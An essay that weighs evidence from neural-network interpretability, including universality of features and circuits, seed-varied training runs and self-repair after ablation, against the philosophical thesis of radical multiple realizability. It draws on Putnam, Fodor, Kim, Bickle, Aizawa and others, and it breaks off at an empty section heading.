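# The universality hypothesis in interpretability as evidence against radical multiple realizability

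## What universality and multiple realizability claim

The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that separately trained artificial neural networks develop much the same internal parts, which detect the same properties of the input and connect in the same ways. Multiple realizability, an older thesis from the philosophy of mind, holds that quite different mechanisms can carry out the same function, such as remembering something or feeling pain. A radical form adds that the mechanisms may differ almost without limit, even among systems of the same kind.

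Machine-learning researchers have discussed universality since about 2015, and philosophers have discussed multiple realizability since the 1960s. The two ideas developed separately, but both apply to a case that researchers can now examine directly, in which many networks with the same architecture perform the same task. Universality predicts that researchers will find the same mechanism repeatedly, while radical multiple realizability, applied to networks, predicts a different mechanism nearly every time.

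### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Numbers that encode an image or a text pass through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, simple units that multiply each output of the previous layer by an adjustable number (a weight), add up the results, and apply a fixed rule to the total. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Engineers choose the architecture (the layout of layers and connections), the data and the training procedure, but they don't set the weights by hand, so they have to find out afterwards what the network computes inside. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this.

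Chance affects at least two parts of training, the starting weights and the order of the data. The computer's random choices all follow from one number, the seed, so changing only the seed produces a second network from the same recipe. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this systematically in *PolyPythias*, a project on the stability of training. They used small language models, which predict the next word or word fragment of a text, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. They added nine models to the existing one at each size, keeping the same code, data and settings, which gave them ten networks per size whose training differed only in the seeds.

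When a network processes an input, each neuron in a layer takes on a value, called its activation. The layer's activations together form a point *h* in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction *φ* in this space, so that the product *φ · h* measures roughly how strongly the property is present. Researchers speak of directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change how the network behaves with respect to that property. They also allow for features with a more complicated shape than a straight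 line.

A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a step of computation. For example, one circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars from wheels at the bottom of an image patch and windows at the top. Finding the same circuit in two networks requires more than finding the same features, because both networks might represent wheels, windows and cars but connect them differently.

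### The universality hypothesis

The standard statement of the universality hypothesis comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by six researchers then at OpenAI. *Zoom In* makes three claims and labels them all speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can rigorously study and understand. The third is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The format comes from three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and his co-authors used the parallel to justify making strong claims that might prove false.

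They described their own evidence for universality as "anecdotal". A couple of low-level visual features, including curve detectors, had been found in several image classifiers, but nobody had yet done the comparative work to show whether such features were typical. They said a researcher would have to characterize a feature carefully, show that it forms in many models, and then find the same pattern of weights linking it to its neighbours in each of them. Correlation between neurons in different networks is not enough, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will respond to many of the same pictures even though they are importantly different features.

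Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could survive if the universality claim were false, but that it would become a different kind of science. If the claim is true in the strongest sense, researchers could build a "periodic table of visual features" and find the same features in model after model. If it is mostly false, they would have to choose a handful of models that matter to society, study them one by one, and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues compared this to a biology in which every species had its own organelles and proteins, where it might make little sense to study cells in general. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over between models and others have to be learned afresh.

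More recent work gives reasons for both optimism and caution. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that behaviour shared by many networks should depend mainly on what those networks have in common, and so should have a simpler description than any single network does. Barez and colleagues, however, warn that if networks converge only loosely, even a complete mechanistic understanding of one model may not generalize to others.

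The wording of the universality hypothesis has changed since 2020. The original claimed that "analogous" features and circuits form across models and tasks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes multiple models developing the same features and circuits, while *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives the narrower claim that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. The narrower claim is more useful for comparison with radical multiple realizability, which concerns one function carried out by many mechanisms. If networks trained on different tasks had nothing in common, the original hypothesis would be false, but the radical thesis would gain no support, because different tasks are different functions. Testing the two claims against each other requires comparing networks trained on the same task.

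Researchers also distinguish weak from strong universality, but they do not all define the terms the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines the strong hypothesis as the claim that the same core features and circuits arise in all models with similar tasks, data and training techniques. For Barez and colleagues, strong universality means that the internal representations themselves converge on a shared form, while weak universality requires only that the algorithms or recurring patterns of computation converge, even if each network encodes them differently. They judge the weak claim to be better supported. A report that "universality holds" is therefore ambiguous, and on some readings it allows considerable variety in internal representations.

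### Multiple realizability, modest and radical

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, illustrate the philosophical thesis with chess. People can play on an ordinary board, with coconuts in the sand, or on a computer, so a pawn can be a piece of wood, a coconut, or a state of the machine. Each is a pawn because of where it starts and how it may move. The thing that fills this role in a given game is the role's realizer.

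A function is multiply realized when it actually has relevantly different realizers. Pawns are multiply realized, because people have used relevantly different things as pawns. Multiple realizability requires only that this be possible. If everyone in history had used identical wooden sets, pawns would still be multiply realizable, since somebody could have used coconuts. In the philosophy of mind, the view opposed to both is type identity, which holds that each higher-level kind is identical to some lower-level kind, as water is to H₂O. Some philosophers believe this of pain, though nobody believes it of pawns.

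The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the definition more exactly. A type *M* is multiply realizable if and only if

- it is possible for a state of type *P* to realize *M*,
- it is possible for a state of type *Q* to realize *M*, and
- *P* ≠ *Q*.

Multiple realizability is a claim about what is possible. A survey of trained networks can show how much variety actually occurs, but it could not show that some other mechanism for a task is impossible, however uniform the networks were. Findings about networks therefore bear primarily on multiple realization and on claims about how common it is.

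Philosophers disagree about which differences between realizers are relevant, but a scratch on a wooden pawn does not make it a new kind of realizer. Multiple realizability also does not imply that any material would do. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, cautions that evidence for multiple realizability is not by itself evidence for realizability in any material.

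The modest thesis holds only that some function has at least two different realizers. Hilary Putnam, who brought the idea into the philosophy of mind, argued for it in 1967 from the range of animals that seem to feel pain. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs have very different nervous systems, so one physical state is unlikely to account for pain in all of them. But this argument leaves open whether realizers vary within a species. Every human pain could be the same sort of neural event, even if pain in an octopus has a different realizer.

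Terence Horgan went much further in 1993, writing that "multiple realizability might well begin at home" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry). He wrote that, for all anyone knew, the beliefs and desires people ascribe to one another might have radically different neural realizers among humans, within a single human, or even within a single human given the structure of their nervous system at one moment. Horgan stressed that nobody knew whether this was so, but later writers who reject reduction have often relied on this stronger idea.

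The radical version rules out an obvious defense of type identity. If humans and octopuses realize pain differently, a defender of type identity can propose one identity for human pain and another for octopus pain. But if realizers vary from person to person, the identities have to be specific to individuals. If they vary from one occasion to the next, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, then even within one person each mental kind corresponds only to a list of alternative physical states.

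Brains make it hard to find out whether Horgan's suspicion is right. People differ in their genes and their histories, and no experimenter can raise the same person ten times over. Networks remove that obstacle, and they suggest a version of the radical thesis that experiments can address:

*Networks of one architecture, trained on the same data, still differ widely in mechanism.*

Some researchers in the field already assume something close to this. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), a paper on the architecture behind most current language models, starts from the premise that training constrains how a network maps inputs to outputs but generally not how the network realizes that mapping internally. If mechanisms do not generalize from one realization to another, it asks, "which explanations are real?" *On the geometry and topology of representations* considers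 what would follow if small networks could learn circuits for the same task that have nothing in common. A large language model might then hold many such circuits at once, which would parallel Horgan's most extreme case, where one system has several realizers at the same time.

Horgan's original claim was about beliefs, desires and neurobiology, so results from image classifiers or small language models bear on it only with a further argument that brains and networks are alike in the relevant respects. These results directly test the more general idea that specifying a function, and even the kind of system that performs it, does little to constrain the mechanism.

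"Universality" here always has the meaning interpretability researchers give it. Physicists use the word for nearly the opposite idea, that systems made of different parts can behave similarly at large scales, which is why the philosopher Robert Batterman could treat universality in physics as a case of multiple realizability.

### Reduction, autonomy and levels of description

Much of the philosophical interest in realizers comes from what they seem to imply about how sciences relate to each other. Reduction means using a lower-level theory to explain or derive a higher-level one, as when physicists derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's laws. Ontological autonomy means that higher-level kinds are not identical to any lower-level kinds. Methodological autonomy means that researchers can study the higher level without studying the lower one. Philosophers have often conflated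 the two kinds of autonomy, and McGrath and Russin argue that multiple realization supports only the ontological kind.

"Higher" and "lower" need some content when the system is a network. Four levels of description will do:

- **Behaviour:** which outputs the network gives for which inputs.
- **Algorithm:** the steps by which it gets from input to output.
- **Representation:** which properties of the input it encodes, and how it arranges them in the space of its activations.
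- **Neurons and weights:** the individual units, their connections and the numbers attached to them.

The list adapts a three-level scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers their physical realization. Separating representation from algorithm helps because researchers often measure how similar two networks' representations are without knowing what either network does with them.

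Circuits are hard to place in any such scheme. Ku and colleagues put them at the level of implementation, along with individual artificial neurons, while Barez and colleagues cite recurring circuits as support for convergence in algorithms or patterns of computation. Depending on the level chosen, a shared circuit is either a common piece of hardware or a common method that might run on different hardware in each network.

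Two networks with equal accuracy may still compute somewhat different functions, and if they do, a difference in their mechanisms is not a case of multiple realization. In experiments by van der Wal and colleagues, models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy whatever their seed. But when the researchers compared answers to individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were small, and some of the disagreement may be guesswork.

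The levels are also formally related, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* sets out using Marr's three levels. A map *g* takes each implementation state to the algorithmic state it realizes, and a map *h* (here not a list of activations) takes each algorithmic state to a computational one. Both maps are many-to-one, so two systems in the same implementation state must agree at both higher levels, but two systems in the same computational state may differ at both lower levels. On this picture, any coarser description allows some multiple realizability.

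Networks provide a trivial example of the point. Renumbering the neurons in a layer and moving their weights with them changes the table of weights but not the computation. All sides accept this kind of variety, but they disagree about whether substantial variety remains once such differences are set aside, and how far up the list it extends.

### Three positions

The first of three answers, the **many-realizers position**, is that the radical thesis is right, or at least the safer assumption. The argument is that training rewards a network for its outputs, largely regardless of how the network produces them, so we should expect separate runs to arrive at different mechanisms.

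The **convergence position** holds that recurring features and circuits count against the radical thesis, because similar systems arrive at similar mechanisms even when the task's definition doesn't require them. Some philosophers also doubt the older evidence for multiple realization in brains. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* that actual, naturally occurring cases of multiple realization are relatively uncommon.

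The **level-relative position** is that whether two networks count as the same depends on the level at which they are described. They may share an algorithm but differ in their circuits, or share features but differ in their weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over universality to comparisons that mix these levels.

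## The argument that one function has many realizers

The many-realizers position goes back to an argument about animals. Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, opposed the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. He accepted that the theory made sense and treated it as an empirical hypothesis, which he thought less likely to be true than a rival. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

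1. If pain is a brain state, there is some physical-chemical state that a creature's brain is in exactly when the creature is in pain.
2. The brains of mammals, reptiles, molluscs and any extraterrestrials that feel pain must all be capable of that state, and no creature incapable of pain can have a brain that is.
3. The theory covers every psychological state, so one state that two species share but realize differently is enough to refute it.
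4. Very probably there is such a state. Hunger, in mammals and octopuses, is a candidate.
5. So the theory is very probably false.

The third step puts the defender of the theory at a disadvantage, because the defender has to be right about every psychological state and the critic about only one. The fourth step is the main empirical claim, and Putnam supported it indirectly, without anatomical evidence. People call an animal thirsty because of how it behaves, and similar behaviour is some reason to expect a similar functional organization, meaning the pattern of causes and effects that links inputs, internal states and outputs. It is a much weaker reason to expect similar physical details. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument does not need the notion of realization, only the claim that one mental state goes with more than one physical state.

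Convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages independently arrive at the same function, has been used both for and against multiple realization. Putnam raised it as a concession to his opponents. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and from different kinds of cells, yet he described them as "virtually identical structures". Parallel evolution might therefore have produced a single physical correlate of pain everywhere in the universe, though he thought this an ambitious hypothesis. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, used convergent evolution to support multiple realization. According to Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, it was one of Block and Fodor's three grounds, along with neurological evidence and the conceivability of machines with minds. The reasoning is that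 under similar pressures, similar traits evolve from whatever each lineage already has, so the mechanisms probably differ.

Both uses are legitimate, so convergent evolution can prove only so much by itself. Lineages that evolve the same function sometimes evolve the same structure and sometimes don't, and only examining the particular function will show which happened. Likewise, separately trained networks that perform a task equally well may use the same mechanism or different ones.

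### Why a list of realizers is not a kind

*Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) concerns the sciences other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology. Fodor accepted that every event these sciences describe is a physical event, but he used the variety among realizers to argue that their laws need not reduce to physical laws.

Suppose a special science has a law that *S₁* situations bring about *S₂* situations. On the classical model, reducing it takes three further laws:

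- *S₁x ↔ P₁x*
- *S₂x ↔ P₂x*
- *P₁x → P₂x*

The first two are bridge laws, which match each term of the higher science with a term of the lower one. The third belongs wholly to the lower science. Together they yield the original law, *S₁x → S₂x*.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law in economics, the generalization that bad money drives out good. Some monetary exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), others dollar bills, others a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covers them all would have to be a list, *P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ*, where ∨ means "or". Since laws also apply to cases that never happen, the list would have to include every possible kind of money. Fodor granted that such a list might be accurate but denied that it would pick out a natural kind, by which he meant roughly a category that appears in a science's laws.

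Fodor argued that the list as a whole need not obey a law, even if each item on it obeys a physical law. He gave the example of two unrelated laws, that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis and that friction causes heat. It follows that whenever there is either sunlight on green plants or friction, there is either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. That statement is true, but hardly anyone would call it a law of nature. Fodor added that anyone who does needs a new account of what a natural kind is.

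This account also explains why the laws of special sciences have exceptions. If a realizer of *S₁* lacks the usual physical connection to any realizer of *S₂*, the higher-level law fails in that case, and the lower-level science can explain why. Splitting the higher-level kind into one kind per realizer would remove the exceptions but also the generalization that made the higher-level science worth having.

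Fodor said only that it was "entirely possible" for nervous systems to achieve a given psychological end by many neural means. He considered what would follow if different neural structures served one function in different organisms, or in one organism at different times, but he said that whether reduction succeeds is an empirical question. His argument is also conditional when applied to artificial neural networks. If separate training runs solved a task by mechanisms with nothing relevant in common, "the circuit for this task" would refer to a list of different mechanisms, and any law about such circuits would have to be stated at a higher level.

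The list of realizers need not be long. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, notes that philosophers have long accepted that jade, which is either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite, is enough to raise the problem for reduction. So Fodor's conclusion could hold even if the radical thesis is false. If every network trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as hours do) used one of two methods, such as the "clock" and "pizza" solutions that researchers have described, that task would have two realizers, not an unlimited variety.

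### Variation within a single brain

Defenders of type identity could reply, as described earlier, that human pain is identical to one physical state and octopus pain to another. Ned Block objected in 1978 that this leaves out what the pains of different creatures have in common that makes them all pains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his objection as a response to variation within one system over time, but the passages quoted by Endicott (1993), in *Species-Specific Properties and More Narrow Reductive Strategies*, are about differences between species, such as Martians and humans or dogs and people. Endicott thought the objection was not decisive, because a reductionist could accept losing cross-species generalizations in exchange for a simpler theory of each species, and there may be few such generalizations to lose.

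Endicott therefore applied the argument within the human species. He acknowledged that some functions have a fairly fixed place in the brain, but gave three reasons why this falls short of a law linking mental kinds to neural ones. Localization is well established for perception and language, but much less so for higher processes such as reasoning. It also varies between people, since some adults have language in both hemispheres, as children do until about age five. And it can change within one person, when another area takes over a function after brain damage.

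The reductionist can respond by narrowing the identities again. Endicott takes this response to its limit, narrowing human pain to Sally's pain and then, since Sally's brain may change, to Sally's pain at 2 a.m. on April 27, 1991. Sally's pain at that moment is not a kind of state, because a kind can occur more than once. Endicott concludes that anything narrow enough to be sure of escaping multiple realization is a particular event rather than a mental property.

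How far down the reductionist must go depends on how often realizers change. The philosopher David Armstrong, whom Endicott quotes, found it "truly bizarre" to suppose that the physiology of human pain differs from occasion to occasion. Endicott replied that the data on individual differences show that it does. But his examples are mostly of recovery from injury and development in childhood. These divide a life into a few long periods, each of which might have its own stable realizer, and a reductionist could accept that. The reductionist must go down to the dated pain at 2 a.m. only if realizers change from moment to moment, and the clinical evidence doesn't settle that part of Horgan's suspicion.

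### Evidence from brains and genes

Later defenders tried to give the argument stronger scientific support. Aizawa and Gillett set aside thought experiments about Martians and argued that, in *Homo sapiens*, many instances of the same psychological properties have distinct neural realizers, both between people and within one person. Elsewhere they went further and argued for "massive" multiple realization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the claim that properties are multiply realized at every level of organization, from the proteins in neurons to human cognition and social interaction.

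Much of the evidence comes from V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual information. Neurons there respond to edges at particular angles, and the layout of these preferred angles differs between animals of the same species. So does the size of the columns of cells that respond more strongly to one eye than the other. In adult animals, a small percentage of dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths through which neurons receive signals, appear or disappear over months. Some patterns still recur, including "pinwheels", in which regions with different preferred angles are arranged around a point.

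Aizawa and Gillett acknowledge that nobody could yet trace these anatomical differences through to the powers of individual neurons and then to a definite psychological capacity. Until someone does, a sceptic can argue that a slightly different layout of V1 matters no more than the scratch on the wooden pawn. The evidence shows that brains vary a great deal in their fine detail, but not how much of that variation affects vision.

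Aizawa later described a form of multiple realization that needs no exotic materials. In what he called compensatory differences, a change in one of the factors that jointly realize a property cancels out a change in another. For example, the electrical resistance of wires made of the same metal depends on length divided by cross-sectional area, so a wire 10 metres long with an area of 1 square millimetre has exactly the same resistance as one 20 metres long with an area of 2 square millimetres. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aizawa was answering Shapiro's charge that supposed multiple realizers either do not differ relevantly or do not share a function.

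Networks' weights can differ in many ways that cancel out. For example, a common type of neuron passes on positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If its incoming weight is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, an input of 5 becomes 10 inside the neuron and contributes 30 to the next layer. Doubling the incoming weight to 4 and halving the outgoing weight to 1.5 makes the same input 20 inside the neuron, but it still contributes 30. Infinitely many other pairs of positive weights have the same product, 6, and so give the same output.

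So at the level of weights, realizers vary without limit. This result is easy to get, though, because both versions of the neuron multiply, apply the same rule and multiply again, just as both wires resist current in the same way. The radical thesis is interesting only as a claim that mechanisms vary, and weights that compensate for each other within one mechanism do little to support that claim.

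Degeneracy, a concept Figdor takes from biology, comes closer to what the thesis requires. A system is degenerate in this sense when structurally different elements can perform the same function or yield the same output. In fruit flies, deleting either of two particular genes causes no gross abnormalities in the nervous system, but deleting both causes major defects. The proteins they encode have no obvious similarity in structure or function, so neither looks like a copy of the other.

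Her main example from the brain is a study by Cathy Price and Karl Friston, who scanned healthy people and people with brain damage as they did tasks such as naming pictures. The damage was in areas that were active in the healthy group, yet the people with damage did the tasks at normal levels, with activity in entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the cortical areas normally active during the tasks was necessary for them.

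Figdor does not count every case of degeneracy as multiple realization. Two kidneys filter blood in the same way, so they are merely duplicates. Reading is harder to classify. A reader can go from the written word to its meaning or sound the word out from its letters, and these are different processes. But if psychologists treat reading by meaning and reading by sound as two functions, each may have just one realizer. Figdor claims only that multiple realization in the brain is a viable empirical hypothesis, which is much weaker than claiming it is "massive".

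### Self-repair in neural networks

Language models show self-repair, which resembles the brain's ability to work around damage. If researchers remove a component, later components sometimes change what they do and make up for part of the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind named this phenomenon after the monster that grew new heads. (This is not the McGrath of the chess example.) They studied factual recall in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is how far the score falls when researchers remove that output and let the later layers respond. If the later layers' outputs did not change, the two measurements would agree.

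For some layers, the layer's own contribution differed sharply from the effect of removing it. If a layer adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 3, later layers must have supplied the other 7. Compensation of roughly 70% was typical, even though the network was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards spare capacity.

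Some AI safety researchers have described such results as the multiple realizability of neural computations. In one respect, the results parallel Horgan's argument more closely than anything in the clinical literature does. A patient who recovers language after a stroke may have a reorganized brain, so the new realizer could be something that the old brain did not contain. But a network's weights stay fixed throughout an ablation experiment, so whatever takes over was already there, which fits Horgan's phrase about the structure of a nervous system at a single moment.

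The backup may be a different mechanism or, like a second kidney, another copy of the same one. Philosophers on both sides accept some version of the requirement that realizers differ in ways that affect how they perform their shared function. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, which defends the view that multiple realization is fairly common, adopts this requirement from the critics. A component's position in the network is not such a difference, so a component in layer 20 that does exactly what one in layer 15 did is only a copy.

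Part of the compensation in Chinchilla fails the test. McGrath and colleagues found that some late layers normally lower the score of the leading answer. When an earlier layer contributes less, these layers lower the score less, so it recovers without the network retrieving the fact by another route.

An earlier experiment, published by Kevin Wang and colleagues in 2022, shows a real takeover more clearly. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". They traced the answer, "Anna", to a few attention heads, components that copy information from one place in a text to another. When they disabled the heads that copied the name, other heads that had contributed little until then took over, and performance barely fell. Several of these backup heads attended to the correct name and copied it, as the originals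 had, but others behaved differently, for instance by attending to both names about equally.

The first sort are spare copies by Figdor's standard. The second sort are better candidates for multiple realization, though even they copy names through attention, and a head that favours neither name may not do all of the original job. The variety here is modest, much less than among the unrelated proteins in the fruit fly.

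Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported in 2024 that self-repair occurs in models of several families and sizes when researchers remove single attention heads. On ordinary text, the repair was usually incomplete and varied a good deal between prompts, sometimes more than making up for the lost effect. One cause was the model's final normalization step, which rescales the combined output of all the layers. Removing a head can change the scale and amplify everything that remains, without any other component taking over the head's role.

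Another difficulty is that a mechanism that only partly restores a network's performance may not realize the same function as the original. The evidence from brain damage has the same problem. People who recover a function after an injury often perform it worse than before, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes it unclear whether the new neural structure realizes the same function. A network that recovers 70% of a score may still give the right answer. Its function has then survived if that function is to name the right person, but not if it is to assign that answer a particular probability. In the second case, the two mechanisms don't realize the same function.

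## The argument that convergence counts against the radical thesis

Neuroscientists often study monkeys to learn about people. This would make little sense if each species had its own way of seeing and remembering, and some philosophers have turned the success of the practice into an argument against widespread multiple realization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the argument to Jaegwon Kim and John Bickle. In outline:

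1. If realizers varied radically between species, experiments on the visual system of macaques would reveal little about human vision.
2. They reveal a great deal.
3. So realizers do not vary radically between species.

A similar argument applies within our own species. If each person realized the same mental state differently, we would not expect brain scans of many people doing the same task to show common areas of activity, but they do.

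Bickle pressed the argument in 1998, but Kim's own claim was narrower. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) wrote that brain research continues because neuroscientists believe, probably with good reason, that members of one species do not differ hugely in how they realize psychological kinds. He did not dispute that different species realize the same psychological kind differently. He also granted that individual differences might turn out to be large, and called it a "fortunate fact" about humans if they are not. The radical thesis concerns systems of the same kind, so Kim's narrower claim is the relevant one.

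Kim also explained why findings should fail to carry over when realizers differ. Suppose geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade, all of them green, and then learn that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite, the other kind of jade. Likewise, a law about human pain would give no reason to expect the same of Martians with a different kind of brain. Bickle's argument reverses this reasoning. If findings do carry over, the underlying mechanisms are probably alike. They could still differ, since nephrite might also be green for a different reason. One shared surface property is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, much weaker than a long list of shared details.

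### Brain maps and their limits

*Multiple Realizability Revisited* (Bechtel and Mundale 1997; longer version 1999) supported the argument with the history of brain mapping. Early in the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas according to their cell types and the thickness of their layers. He compared 55 mammal species and gave matching areas the same number across species. Later researchers divided the macaque's visual cortex into 32 areas, assuming that the human visual cortex was organized similarly. Experiments on monkeys with brain damage also suggested that one visual pathway is used to identify objects and another to locate them. Researchers then applied this division to human vision, although the two pathways turned out to be less separate than first thought.

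Bechtel and Mundale also used brain scans to argue against multiple realizability. The signals are noisy, so researchers fit different people's brains to a common template and average the results. If the same task engaged unrelated areas in different people, averaging should leave no visible pattern. Bechtel and Mundale took the patterns that remain as a sign that brains have much more in common than multiple realizability would allow, and called the thesis "a bad wager". But averaging also removes individual differences, so it can show that people share a pattern but not how much they vary around it.

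Aizawa (2009), in *Neuroscience and multiple realization*, rejected the inference from brain maps to common realizers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that Bechtel and Mundale had misdescribed how the mapping studies work, and that multiple realization would not stop anyone from comparing brains across species or using psychological functions to map them. In his blog post *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, he uses cars to illustrate that a common location does not imply a common mechanism. A tailpipe is always at the far end of the exhaust system, but tailpipes vary in structure. Similarly, V1 might do the same job in every human brain while its neurons are organized differently in each.

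Commenters on the post objected that neuroscientists define V1 partly by how its cells are organized, so two brains that share the area already share some structure. Another commenter suggested that Bechtel and Mundale needed only the weaker claim that common mechanisms best explain why findings carry over. Aizawa answered that they had given no argument for that claim. He is right that location alone does not determine the mechanism. Brodmann's maps show more than location, but areas with similar cell types and layers could still be wired differently.

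Bickle later found a better example in the chemistry of memory. In fruit flies, sea slugs and mice, the same chain of molecular signals helps turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Experimenters have altered a single protein in the chain and produced animals that have working short-term memory but cannot form long-term memories. These interventions provide evidence about how long-term memories are formed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aizawa replied that the proteins, and the genes that encode them, differ across species. So even this case looks uniform or varied depending on how finely one describes it.

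### A version for neural networks

Kim, Bickle, and Bechtel and Mundale were writing about brains. The following reconstruction replaces findings from one species with findings from one network:

1. If networks with the same architecture, task and training data had mechanisms that varied almost without limit, an accurate description of the mechanism in one would seldom fit another.
2. Such descriptions often do fit other, separately trained networks.
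3. The descriptions cover how the networks perform the task, in enough detail that a relevantly different mechanism would not fit them.
4. So the mechanisms of such networks do not vary almost without limit.

Premise 1 is Bickle's, with networks in place of species. Premise 2 is a version of the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues did not direct at any thesis about realizers. Premise 3 has no source in these writings and was added to the reconstruction because of Aizawa's reply. These writings also don't combine the premises into an argument against the radical thesis.

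How much variety the argument rules out depends on how often findings carry over. Suppose that each network in a large population uses exactly one mechanism, and that mechanism *i* has a share *pᵢ* of the population. The probability that two networks chosen at random use the same mechanism is

*r = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …*

This sum can never exceed the largest share. So if 80% of pairs match, at least 80% of the networks use the same mechanism, though the rest may all differ from one another. Half of all pairs match if the networks are split evenly between two mechanisms, and almost none match if every network has its own. A high value of *r* would therefore refute the radical thesis but not the modest one, which needs only two realizers. To estimate *r* fairly, researchers have to report failures as well as successes. If they look for curve detectors in many networks and publish only when they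 find them, networks will seem more alike than they are.

Aizawa's distinction between location and mechanism applies to some findings about networks and not to others. Two language models could both rely most on their middle layers to recall facts, or both represent whether a sentence is a question, and still do these things in different ways. A circuit is more specific because it shows how a network computes a feature. A classifier that recognized cars by their headlights and number plates would share InceptionV1's car feature but not its circuit of windows and wheels. Aizawa's reply therefore holds when researchers have found only the same feature in two networks, but it is much weaker when they have traced the same circuit in both.

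Aizawa and Gillett also objected that Bechtel and Mundale's reasoning relies on a false principle, that neuroscience and psychology cannot constrain each other if psychological properties have many neural realizers. They argued that realizers have to produce the property they realize, so knowledge of either one limits the plausible hypotheses about the other, however many kinds of realizer there are. They cite Brian Keeley's work on electric fish, in which separate lineages evolved different mechanisms to avoid jamming one another's signals. Research on the behaviour and research on the mechanisms inform each other. The network version of the argument doesn't need the false principle, because its first premise is about whether a description of one mechanism is true of another system, not whether it is useful to other researchers.

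In *Testing Multiple Realizability*, Sungsu Kim objected to Bechtel and Mundale's use of homologous traits, which species inherit from a common ancestor. Similarity between such traits is unsurprising, and Sungsu Kim argued that only similar traits with separate origins can test multiple realizability. Shapiro, himself a critic of multiple realization, made a similar complaint in 2008.

Networks trained from different seeds are only partly independent. They inherit no weights from a common ancestor, but they share an architecture, a training procedure and data. These shared factors would seriously weaken an argument that no function has two realizers. They matter much less in an argument against the radical thesis, because that thesis predicts wide variety even among systems that share them.

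### Entangled functions and narrow ones

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) considers how much realizers could vary, given everything that a brain has to do. Philosophers' usual examples, such as the mousetrap, have a single purpose that many different devices can serve. In the brain, however, evolution has tangled signalling together with metabolism and other processes. ATP, for instance, supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between neurons, so a substitute would have to do both. Each additional job that a part performs rules out some of its possible replacements, so a system with many entangled functions may have very few possible realizers.

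Cao limits this conclusion to the brain's functions taken together. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about multiple realization of very specific capacities shown under restrictive conditions, because far fewer properties of the realizer matter in those cases. She cites neural network models of perception as relatively successful alternative realizations of narrow capacities, but notes that their tasks strongly constrain which architectures work.

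Most studies of circuits test narrow capacities, such as modular addition or completing a sentence with the right name. Cao leaves the most room for variety in these cases, so her argument lends little support to the second premise there. If separately trained networks learn the same mechanism for such a task, something other than entanglement must explain it. Finding different mechanisms wouldn't show that networks with many interdependent abilities would differ as much. A related idea in machine learning, the contravariance principle, is that harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions.

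### Different mechanisms or different functions?

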